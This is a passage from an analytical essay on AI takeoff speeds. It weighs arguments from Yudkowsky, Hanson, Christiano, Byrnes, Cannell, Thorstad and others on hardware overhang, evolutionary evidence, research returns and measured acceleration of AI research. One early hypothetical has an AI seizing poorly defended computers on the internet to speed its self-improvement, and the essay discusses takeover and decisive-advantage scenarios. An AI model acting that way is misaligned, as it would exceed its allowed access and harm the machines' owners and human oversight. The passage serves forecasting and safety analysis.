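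Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion, because the two lines separated long enough ago for a good deal of complex adaptation. Six million years is about 240,000 generations of 25 years. If each mutation took 768 generations to spread, more than 300 with a 3% advantage could have spread one after another, and many more if they spread at the same time. He also noted that evolution cannot literally add a missing gear, since it never builds a machine around a gap. Anyone who believes in a final set of changes has to say what they were. His own candidates were the brain's ability to model or control itself and a change in motivation, such as greater curiosity. If the change was in motivation, he would not expect the same jump in AI.

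Another reason was hardware. Processors in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain uses so many neurons at once mostly to make up for their slowness, and that a midsize cluster of computers could think much faster than a person if someone knew how to program it. He didn't calculate how much work each neuron does, so the speed comparison alone doesn't show that there was an overhang.

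An AI could also acquire computing power suddenly. Yudkowsky imagined one that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, but then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet or rents more. He allowed that 10,000 times the computing power might make it only ten times as fast. The work would then take five years instead of fifty, which is a large change but not a hard takeoff unless the improvements also speed up the work.

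Finally, he expected a jump in insight when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. Such a system would use its understanding of AI design to search for better designs, whereas evolution could only try small changes.

Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could calculate the course of a takeoff. A reader objected that he therefore couldn't rule out a gentle one. He replied that human timescales are a narrow range, so AI will probably be either too slow to matter or too fast to follow. The chance of landing in that range depends on how one spreads the probability. If every power of ten between an hour and ten thousand years is equally likely, a takeoff lasting between one and thirty years has a probability of about 19%. Human timescales also become more likely because people do all the early research and build all the early hardware.

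### Hanson's many pieces

Hanson replied that powerful minds come from accumulating many inventions and pieces of knowledge, most of them minor. Different teams produce these pieces and can borrow from one another, so one project is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. He thought change could be fast, and described human history as a series of periods of exponential growth, each with a shorter doubling time than the one before. But he disagreed that a single system could go through such a change alone.

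According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be simulations of particular people's brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. But his claim about accumulated pieces doesn't depend on that forecast. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano revived several of Hanson's arguments and added new ones in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018).

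### Chimpanzees, people and culture

Christiano responded to the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that they are poor at science and technology because evolution never selected for those skills. AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, so he expected the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee to be far more useful than a chimpanzee. He thought such a system would have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in 2018.

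A reader raised the harder case of John von Neumann, a mathematician whose brain was roughly the same size as an average person's but far better at producing technology. Christiano replied that his answer still applies to differences between people but is weaker there, because evolution came closer to selecting people for technical ability than to selecting chimpanzees for it.

Much of the gap between the species may come from culture rather than the brain. A person raised without language, tools or teachers would not build rockets. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that culture lets each generation pass on part of what it learned, and that learning within a lifetime is much faster than genetic change. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of the results reached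 the next generation, that would amount to about 120,000 updates, compared with a single round of natural selection.

Culture can also turn a gradual change in brains into a sudden change in achievement. Suppose each generation invents ten useful techniques and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. The stock of techniques settles at 10 / (1 − r), where r is the share passed on:

| Share passed on | Techniques in the long run |
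|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 |

Slightly better memory or speech could produce the improvement from 90% to 99%, which multiplies the stock tenfold. An observer who saw only the tools might infer that the brain had gained a powerful new part.

If this is what happened, AI developers have less reason to expect the same jump, because language models start with a large share of human culture in their training text. They could still see a different jump, because AI systems can copy everything they have learned exactly, which no human teacher can do. A method for merging what many copies learn separately would again improve how knowledge is passed on.

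*Continuing the takeoffs debate* tests Christiano's answer by asking whether simple changes to chimpanzees would make them much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will keep finding all the simple, powerful changes to their AIs. One reader of the post argues that if no simple change would have worked on chimpanzees, our ancestors must have crossed a fairly sharp threshold, and we should expect one in AI too. Another thinks that simple changes obviously existed, since humans evolved, and that what matters is whether engineers would overlook such changes. Engineers could overlook one for a while, as they have overlooked simple ideas before. But companies now test so many variations that they would probably find a simple change with a very large effect before long, provided it works on the kind of system they are building.

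### One gaming GPU and thirty years of work

*Foom & Doom 1* makes a detailed case for all three premises. In 2025 Byrnes did not expect large language models ever to reach superintelligence. He expected a different kind of AI, one that works like the brain, to arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years".

He cites the human cortex as proof that the algorithm exists. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what its six or so layers do. He argues that if one of these theories were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into a simulation that does what the cortex does, including inventing new sciences and running billion-dollar companies. No theory has yet led to such a simulation, so he concludes that a very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

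The cortex proves that such an algorithm exists, but not that it differs much from the ones engineers already use. One commenter quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that several alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, match its performance without clearly beating it, as if the same limit applied to all of them. Another commenter replies that this may be a limit of the whole approach.

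These are Byrnes's guesses about the new kind of AI:

| Quantity | Guess |
|---|---|
| Hardware to run or train one human-level system | About one consumer gaming GPU (graphics processor) |
| Computation for training | A thousandth of GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Training time on around ten data-centre chips | A couple of weeks |
| Research from first impressive results to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
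| Elapsed time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |

Byrnes's hardware figures are consistent. Ten Nvidia H100 chips perform about 10^16 operations per second, or roughly 10^22 over a two-week training run. The figures also imply an enormous hardware overhang, because the computation used to train Grok 4 would be enough for 25,000 such runs. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems as soon as the first one exists.

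He says these figures come largely from his opinions about what the brain computes, and he does not defend them in the essay. But the overhang doesn't depend on his exact numbers. A brain performs roughly 10^24 operations in 32 years, which is fifty times his estimate for training, and Grok 4's compute budget was still 500 times larger. A commenter estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, another rough figure for a human lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025. So if engineers find an algorithm as efficient as the brain, the hardware to run many copies of it already exists, though they might first find a much less efficient one.

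Thirty person-years is two years' work for a team of fifteen. By Byrnes's reading, the scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of research between the same two points. He expects so little research to be needed because he thinks nearly all the difficulty comes earlier, before the systems impress anyone. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks imitation stops helping near the limits of what people already know. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did in chess. He points to children who grew up without a grammatical language and created one, such as those who developed Nicaraguan Sign Language. He argues that whatever lets a system reach human understanding this way should also let it go further.

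Such a system would therefore be almost finished by the time it could do valuable work that language models can't. At the low end of his range, a single training run takes the system from unimpressive to superintelligent, perhaps within a week. The two years at the high end start before the system reaches human level, so the part that counts as takeoff could be much shorter.

The jump Byrnes expects does not require AI to improve itself. He uses a formula from Bostrom, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. *AI 2027* and similar forecasts predict that the difficulty will keep rising, but that AIs doing research will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low all the way from the first impressive results to superintelligence, so ordinary human effort would be enough. He thinks any AI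 good enough to transform AI research would already have passed the critical point.

He accepts that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have built them years earlier. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. These show that people can miss a valuable idea for a long time. But wheeled suitcases did not outperform every other product, and no industry was spending hundreds of billions of dollars to find them.

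### Weaker versions and spare hardware

In the discussion of the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that a 30-page guide could convey much of how language models work, although the models took years to develop. A simple core therefore does not guarantee a short period of research. Byrnes answered that people easily overstate the complexity of the brain, and asked what the years of work on language models had consisted of.

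Greenblatt also expects weaker versions of any new kind of AI to come first. Developers would combine them with language models and train them on human text, which would make the change more gradual. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. He gives the example of someone who hears a remark she doesn't understand and asks what it means. A reflex to repeat the remark would get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt replied that people do learn a great deal from what others say and do, and that developers need only find some way to use the same data. Byrnes's example counts against one crude way of adding imitation to a new kind of AI, and developers could try many others.

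Byrnes challenges those who expect a gradual takeoff to say what would hold a system below superintelligence for years without also stopping it from being impressive. Greenblatt answers that the first version might be inefficient, needing a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, and he expects closing that gap to take a while. He thinks somebody with a huge cluster would have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

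Greenblatt also disputes the lesson Byrnes draws from games. Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability, and AlphaZero was not the first to reach it. Greenblatt measures this range in standard deviations (SD), which describe how widely people differ. He places a skilled player 2 SD above the median player and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5 SD, a gap of 5.5 SD. From the training record of AlphaGo Zero, he estimates that ten times the computation adds 2 to 4 SD, so crossing the gap takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much. For general AI near the level of top humans, he expects ten times the computation to add only 1.2 SD, so the same gap would take about 40,000 times as much.

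How long that takes depends on the hardware overhang. If the first human-level system already uses the largest available cluster, its developers must wait for more chips and better algorithms. With training computation growing fivefold and algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, a 40,000-fold increase in effective computation takes about four years. But if the first such system needs only Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a developer with as much computation as Grok 4's training used could multiply that by 25,000 immediately. Even if each tenfold increase adds only 1.2 SD, the gain would be 5.3 SD, nearly the whole distance. Spare hardware could therefore produce a jump even if extra computation brings only modest returns.

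Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to the pure version of Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any better-equipped group. He thinks smaller jumps are more likely. He gives about a 10% chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress will happen before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that one will happen at any time before extreme superintelligence.

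He also thinks the huge investment in AI is evidence for gradual takeoff, because the gradual view predicted it and the sudden view made almost no prediction about earlier systems. He thinks this evidence favors gradual takeoff by about two to one. Someone who was 90% confident in a sudden takeoff should then drop to about 82%, and someone who was 50% confident should drop to a third.

### Evolution as evidence against a jump

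Another commenter argues against a sudden jump from the same evolutionary premise. Evolution works by local search, keeping small changes that help. The brain's algorithm must therefore consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared, unless it is so simple that evolution could find it in about one step. Engineers who discovered only some of these innovations should get a partly capable system, perhaps one that is very expensive to run or matches only an unskilled worker. The commenter uses twenty innovations as an illustration and notes that the genome has plenty of room for them.

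The panel of switches with a single lamp allows a sudden jump to success, but blind search almost never succeeds on it. With a lamp on every switch, blind search succeeds easily, but only by passing through every level of partial success. Similarly, if intelligence is easy to evolve because each small improvement helps, then partial intelligence is useful. Anyone who argues from Non-hard Intelligence to a hard takeoff therefore needs intelligence to improve gradually under evolution but jump suddenly when engineers build it. Under Hard Intelligence there could be a sudden jump, but then evolution's success gives engineers little reason to expect that they will find the algorithm.

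One limit of the argument, which its proposer acknowledges, is that a single useful step could supply most of the value. Blind search by every creature that has ever lived could find at most about 133 bits in one step. This restricts how much new design a lucky step can contain, but not how much the step achieves. For example, a mutation that lets the cortex keep growing for longer might take only a few bits.

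Engineers may also find the parts of intelligence in a different order from evolution. A third commenter compares the brain with a modern steam engine, which inventors developed from cruder engines that all worked. Someone who copies the modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The same commenter suggests that rats may already have all the fundamental ideas, and that later evolution dealt with problems such as supplying blood and preventing brain cancer. An engineer could skip those problems and scale up by changing one number and buying more GPUs.

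Byrnes replies that nothing in the brain's evolution contradicts him. He accepts that brain-like AI will work worse before it works better, but says that getting from one stage to the other could take thirty person-years of work or less. A partial version might be as capable as a mouse and still attract no attention, because language models would be far more useful. He also doubts that developers could add the brain's parts to language models one at a time. He thinks that the cortex is the essential part, and that AI researchers already know and use the others, such as feedback loops and learning from rewards.

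A sudden jump is still possible under this reply, since something that helps an animal forage may be useless to a software company. But evolution provides no evidence for such a jump. Byrnes has to show separately that the remaining steps are few and quick, and his critic asked why there should be a lot of work before the first impressive system and hardly any afterwards. His best answer is the comparison with AlphaZero, but Go is a much narrower task, with a perfect simulator and an exact score.

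### How many improvements did language models need?

In a note added to his essay in July 2026, Byrnes called it somewhat misleading to attribute language models' efficiency to a long series of algorithmic improvements, as many people do. So far as this view is true, he said, it reflects the models' dependence on data and computing power, which brain-like AI would not share. He cited *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), his answer to the question he had asked Greenblatt.

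The post contrasts two views of machine learning. In the first, researchers who try a new approach soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. In the second, they need thousands of person-years to find a large collection of improvements, which together make the system many times as efficient. Byrnes favours the first view, which fits a sudden takeoff, while Hanson's position is closer to the second.

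His main evidence is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that training algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much efficiency was lost. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a factor of ten. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the total to innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of computation, mainly the transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data.

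Most of the progress in language models depended on a few ideas, as the first premise requires. These ideas produced no sudden jump, because their full benefit appeared only as companies built larger computers over several years. If those computers had already been sitting idle when researchers invented the transformer, much of the benefit could have arrived at once. Language models therefore give some support for a compact core, and their gradual rise may be due to the lack of an overhang of unused computing power.

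Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the hardware and 8 from better data. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. He also says he has no experience training language models and that the comparison with brain-like AI is not very strong evidence either way.

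A reader objects that the post leaves out some of the largest improvements. The reader argues that training with human feedback and on problems with checkable answers should count as a gain in efficiency, because it lets a small model match a much larger one without that training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates how much less computation is needed each year to reach an existing level of capability. It puts the reduction at a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on the method, and forecasts a factor of about 20 for the next year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

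That figure includes gains from better data and from copying the abilities of stronger models, so it does not contradict Byrnes's much lower estimate for learning algorithms alone. The gains matter for takeoff whatever their cause, because if the computation needed for a human-level system falls twentyfold in a year, its developers can then run twenty times as many copies on the same chips.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff in 2026

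Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would still transform the world, producing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. The most powerful systems would therefore appear in a world that earlier AI had already changed enormously.

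His test for a gradual takeoff is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so even his "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a later model of this kind, by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs to being able to do all of them in about three years, with no sudden jump.

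The word "slow" caused some of the disagreement. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than a sudden one, and tentatively predicts that it would on average. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) debate, Yudkowsky complained that people who expected a slow takeoff usually also expected AI to have its large effects later, regardless of what their definition implied.

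By 2026 much of what Christiano predicted about the approach to human-level AI had happened. Large companies, rather than a small group, built a long series of useful systems, each somewhat better than the last, and investment grew with them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Christiano expected gradual acceleration, but the early part of a hard takeoff driven by AI research might look the same.

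His economic test hasn't been resolved yet, and it will be harder to pass if the short forecasts are right. If AI better than the best human research teams arrives in 2027, and world output first doubles within a year soon after 2030, there will hardly be time for a four-year doubling first. Superintelligence could also arrive before output changes much, since factories and power stations take years to build. The test would then be a poor measure of how suddenly AI itself had improved.

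The record of language models does not affect Byrnes's main claim, because his forecast is about a different kind of AI. It does weaken his expectation that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like a code library or a search engine, while people discovered the new kind. In 2025 he used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a stubborn problem, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026. If such systems also find the brain's algorithm, the discovery could still produce a sudden jump, but the world would already have very capable AI. Byrnes considered this possibility in 2025 and wrote that he wasn't sure it mattered, because he was more concerned with what would happen after the discovery.

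## Does the difficulty stay bounded above the human level?

Evolution has produced nothing more intelligent than humans, so its success puts an upper bound only on the difficulty of reaching the human level. This would be true even if intelligence evolved on every planet with life. The formula E / (p × a) therefore applies only to finding an algorithm as good as the brain's.

The lack of a precedent for intelligence above the human level isn't evidence that it's hard to achieve. No animal flies faster than sound, but a pilot did so 44 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Evolution also had little time to improve on us before we built computers. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and the 480 generations since then are too few for even a mutation with a 3% advantage to spread through a large population.

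The limit extends a little past what one person can do. Evolution produced John von Neumann as well as the average person, and engineers who matched his brain on a computer could copy it and run it faster. But a hard takeoff ends with AI far better than the best people at nearly everything. To reach that conclusion, most versions of the argument must also claim that improvement stays easy above the human level. Byrnes thinks a few person-years of human work would be enough. Others expect AI to do the research, so they need each gain to make AI capable enough to achieve the next.

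### Chain reactions

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains this condition with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

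It grew that slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 without those late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Delays matter for AI too, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI resembles uranium. An AI that improves by rewriting its own software can use each gain almost at once, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years.

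He describes three possibilities for AI:

- **k well below 1.** Each improvement takes so much more work than the last that self-improvement soon stops. Suppose that w units of work produce a gain of log(w). A million units then produce a gain of 13.8, and putting those 13.8 units back into the work raises the gain by only one part in a million.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI adds to the world economy gradually, much as people do now. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the economy would eventually double every month to every year.
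- **k well above 1.** An AI improves its own software or acquires more computers, uses its new abilities to improve further, and goes far beyond people before anyone builds a new chip factory.

An intelligence explosion needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence leads to a proportional increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Evolution can't provide a direct test of this thesis, because natural selection doesn't become a better designer when it produces a better brain.

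### The evidence from human ancestors

Yudkowsky's evolutionary evidence is the pace at which our ancestors' brains improved. If each gain in intelligence had been far harder than the last, the later stages should have taken far longer. He points out that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. By the usual fossil dates, *Australopithecus* appeared about 4 million years ago, *Homo erectus* about 2 million and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000, so the two stages took about 2 million and 1.7 million years.

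Hanson's lock analogy is a reason not to read too much into similar intervals. But it applies only to hard steps, and the dates of events in Earth's history allow at most one of those in the last six million years. Ordinary selection must have produced the other changes in that period, and it shows no sign of slowing down.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Yudkowsky calls this short version of it "incredibly oversimplified". Years are a poor measure of the amount of selection, which also depends on population size and how strongly intelligence affected survival. Much of the difference in achievement between *Homo erectus* and us may also come from culture. At best, the fossils show that returns had not collapsed by the time evolution reached us. They make a collapse just above our level less likely, because nothing about that level looks special, but they can't show how far the trend continues.

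Yudkowsky's other argument comes from human history. Farming, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries, but none let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve how those neurons learn. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so he expects its progress to accelerate much more sharply than ours did. This is a good reason to expect faster progress from AI than from people, although it doesn't show that the acceleration will continue.

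### Are brains already close to the limit?

Minds much larger and faster than ours seem physically possible, because computers don't share the brain's limits on size and speed. Yudkowsky has written that the brain uses about half a million times more energy for its computation than the thermodynamic limit requires, and that its software must be well under 1% as efficient as possible.

The engineer Jacob Cannell disputes this in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts. A machine a million times as efficient would have about one electronvolt for each operation, which he says is too little for ordinary, irreversible computation to be reliable. Reversible computers, which would avoid this limit, may be possible, but he expects them to be much larger, slower or more fragile. He therefore thinks the brain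 is close to a frontier where no design can improve in one respect without getting worse in another.

Even if Cannell is right about energy, that would not keep AI near the human level. The brain has to run on the 10 or 20 watts an animal can supply, but a company can use far more power. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much as five million brains at 20 watts each, so its owners can run a machine that is far less efficient than a brain and still far more capable. People also differ enormously in scientific ability although their brains use about the same power, so there is a lot of room for better minds even if the brain's hardware is already efficient.

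Cannell's argument about software counts more strongly against a hard takeoff. Evolution tried a vast range of brains over hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar solutions in distantly related lineages. Researchers have since rediscovered the same general approach, neural networks that learn from experience. He infers that a radically better method probably doesn't exist or is extremely hard to find. On this view, the convergence is evidence both that human-level AI is feasible and that a great leap beyond it is unlikely.

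He also points to video games. Each new console let programmers do things that were impossible before, but within a few years they had found nearly everything it could do. No programmer, however clever, could run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari. If AI software works the same way, an AI that improves its own code on a fixed set of computers will soon run out of improvements.

Evolution's designs are weaker evidence about the best possible software, because natural selection tested only brains that an animal could grow and feed. The rediscovered approach has also improved a great deal since researchers settled on it. The algorithms for training language models have become about three times as efficient each year. But an objector could answer that those algorithms started far below the brain's efficiency and are still catching up. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much computation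 as a human brain does in its first 32 years, so even a 500-fold gain in efficiency might only match the brain.

Cannell then asks how quickly an AI could improve using only existing hardware. He assumes that the world has a million high-end GPUs, which together perform about 10^26 FLOP a day, and that each new level of ability takes ten times as much training as the last. If training human-level AI takes 10^26 FLOP, the next level takes 10^27, or ten days on all of those GPUs. If human-level AI takes only 10^24, the AI could gain two levels in little more than a day, and a third about ten days later.

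The stock of chips has since grown. Grok 4's training alone took as much computation as Cannell's million GPUs could do in five days. He expected such growth, but argued that by the time there is enough hardware for a sudden takeoff, people with ordinary AI will also be more capable. He concludes that foom, meaning a rise to the ability of a whole civilisation within days or hours, is possible but unlikely. His hardware limits do much less to rule out a takeoff lasting several months, which would also count as hard by the usual definition.

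### Good ideas get harder to find

A view known on the online forum LessWrong as the Hard Intelligence Hypothesis holds that designing a more intelligent system becomes harder so quickly that progress would soon slow down in a line of AIs, each designing the next. It differs from Shulman and Bostrom's similarly named Hard Intelligence, which is about how hard it was for evolution to reach the human level. Reaching the human level could be easy and going beyond it hard, or the reverse.

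The philosopher David Thorstad gives the best-documented argument for something like this in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's law, while the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold.

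Thorstad accepts that AI researchers would be better than people at keeping up with a large body of knowledge, but he argues that they would still run out of easy discoveries, as human researchers do. Over many rounds of self-improvement, even a slow decline in research productivity would add up to a large one.

Thorstad also considers how much growth an intelligence explosion requires. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Many accounts therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. World population grew that way for much of the twentieth century, and a famous model from 1960 had it reaching infinity in 2026, but population growth slowed instead. Thorstad concludes that anyone who predicts a long period of hyperbolic growth needs extraordinary evidence.

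His examples establish that ideas get harder to find, and most believers in a takeoff agree. They disagree with him about whether research effort can grow fast enough to compensate. Moore's law continued for four decades because companies kept hiring more engineers. Drug companies could not increase their efforts fortyfold every few decades, but if an AI company's product can do research, each success adds to the workforce.

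### How much must each improvement help?

Economists have a simple model for this. Hardware is fixed, and software performance is how efficiently software uses it, so software that is twice as good can do the same work with half the computation. The central quantity, r, is how many times software performance doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the model, AI does all the research, and doubling software performance doubles the rate of research because twice as many copies can run on the same chips. The simplest version also assumes that two researchers working in parallel achieve exactly twice as much as one.

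Suppose r is 1.2. To double software performance once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But the AI does research twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes only 1.78 / 2, or about 0.89, times as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating.

If r is 0.7, the same calculation shows that each doubling takes 2^(1/0.7), or 2.69, times as much research as the last. The AI is again twice as fast, so each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long, and progress slows down. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The dividing line is r = 1, where ideas get harder to find exactly as fast as the researchers improve.

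The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a month. The last column uses Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate that reaching a strongly superhuman level takes 40,000 times as much effective computation as reaching a skilled person's level.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to improve 1,000-fold | Time to improve 40,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 1,500 years | 365,000 years |
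| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years | 22 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months | 8 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |

A modest difference in r can therefore separate a hard takeoff from one that lasts two decades. The length of the first doubling also matters. If it took a year instead of a month, every time in the table would be twelve times as long, and a 40,000-fold improvement would take more than seven years even with r at 1.2. If it took only a day, the takeoff would still be hard with r a little below 1.

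Taken literally, the model predicts infinite performance in a finite time whenever r is above 1. With r at 1.2, this takes about nine times as long as the first doubling. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so r must fall below 1 at some point. A hard takeoff only requires r to stay high until AI is far beyond the human level.

### Estimates of r

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, found in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that, on the evidence so far, feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Its paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate, at least initially.

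The same paper's central estimate is that when AI first takes over all the research, progress would be eight times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a range from 2 to 32 times. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year in that period, their efficiency doubled every seven and a half months. At eight times that speed, the first doubling takes just under a month, as in the table. It takes nearly four months at the low end of the range and about a week at the high end.

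Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates returns to R&D for several kinds of software, including chess programs. Chess is useful because it has unusually detailed records, while most fields have too little data on how software improved and how much work that took. The essay *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. These estimates place substantial weight on returns above 1, but their ranges also include values below 1.

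These ranges are wide because researchers can't measure research effort or progress well. Companies rarely disclose how much effort went into an improvement. The number of researchers is a poor substitute because the computing power available for their experiments also grew each year. Progress is just as hard to measure, since a method may save a lot of computation in one system and very little in another. The same essay therefore recommends experiments instead of more analysis of old records.

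From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, in line with Moore's law, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or slightly more than four doublings. Thorstad's own example of declining productivity therefore has an r of about 5, meaning about five doublings of performance for each doubling of effort. That is far above the level at which progress would accelerate if the chips could do the research themselves. Research can thus become eighteen times less productive without r falling anywhere near that level. The example doesn't show that r is 5 for AI software, and hardware designers also had to build factories.

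### Do experiments hold research back?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests need a lot of computing power. If AI makes researchers a hundred times faster but the number of chips stays the same, they could spend most of their time waiting for results. Thorstad makes the general point that if you speed up nine-tenths of a process but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast, however much you speed up the first part.

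A milder version of the objection treats labour and computing power as partial substitutes. Economists often use a Cobb-Douglas function for this. If the two inputs are equally important, the rate of research grows with the square root of labour, so doubling labour speeds up research by only 41%. The same adjustment can represent duplicated effort when many researchers work in parallel.

A bottleneck in computing power raises the value of r that acceleration requires. If the rate of research grows as labour to the power λ, each doubling of software performance takes 2^(1/r − λ) times as long as the last. When λ is one half, r must be above 2. At an r of 1.2, each doubling then takes 26% longer than the one before, so progress gradually slows, whereas without the bottleneck it would accelerate. Forethought's median of 1.2 already includes an adjustment for computing power, so applying this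 correction to it would count the bottleneck twice. But an estimate based on past progress that leaves out the bottleneck could easily be twice as high as it should be.

Researchers with more time to think can get around the bottleneck by choosing better experiments, running small ones before large ones and stopping failures earlier. More efficient software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. It is uncertain how much these methods can help, because some improvements appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of the most important innovations in language models grew with the amount of computation. An AI limited to small experiments might therefore never discover the next such innovation.

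### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Until recently, most of the evidence came from AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

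A better source appeared in November 2026, after METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

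Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also points out that the index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers. Progress on messier work could therefore be slower. METR did find that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change.

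METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI, but they know more than they could from released models alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public record alone might reflect one sudden improvement, with the model Mythos, and otherwise the old rate of progress. Scores for unreleased models make that explanation much less likely.

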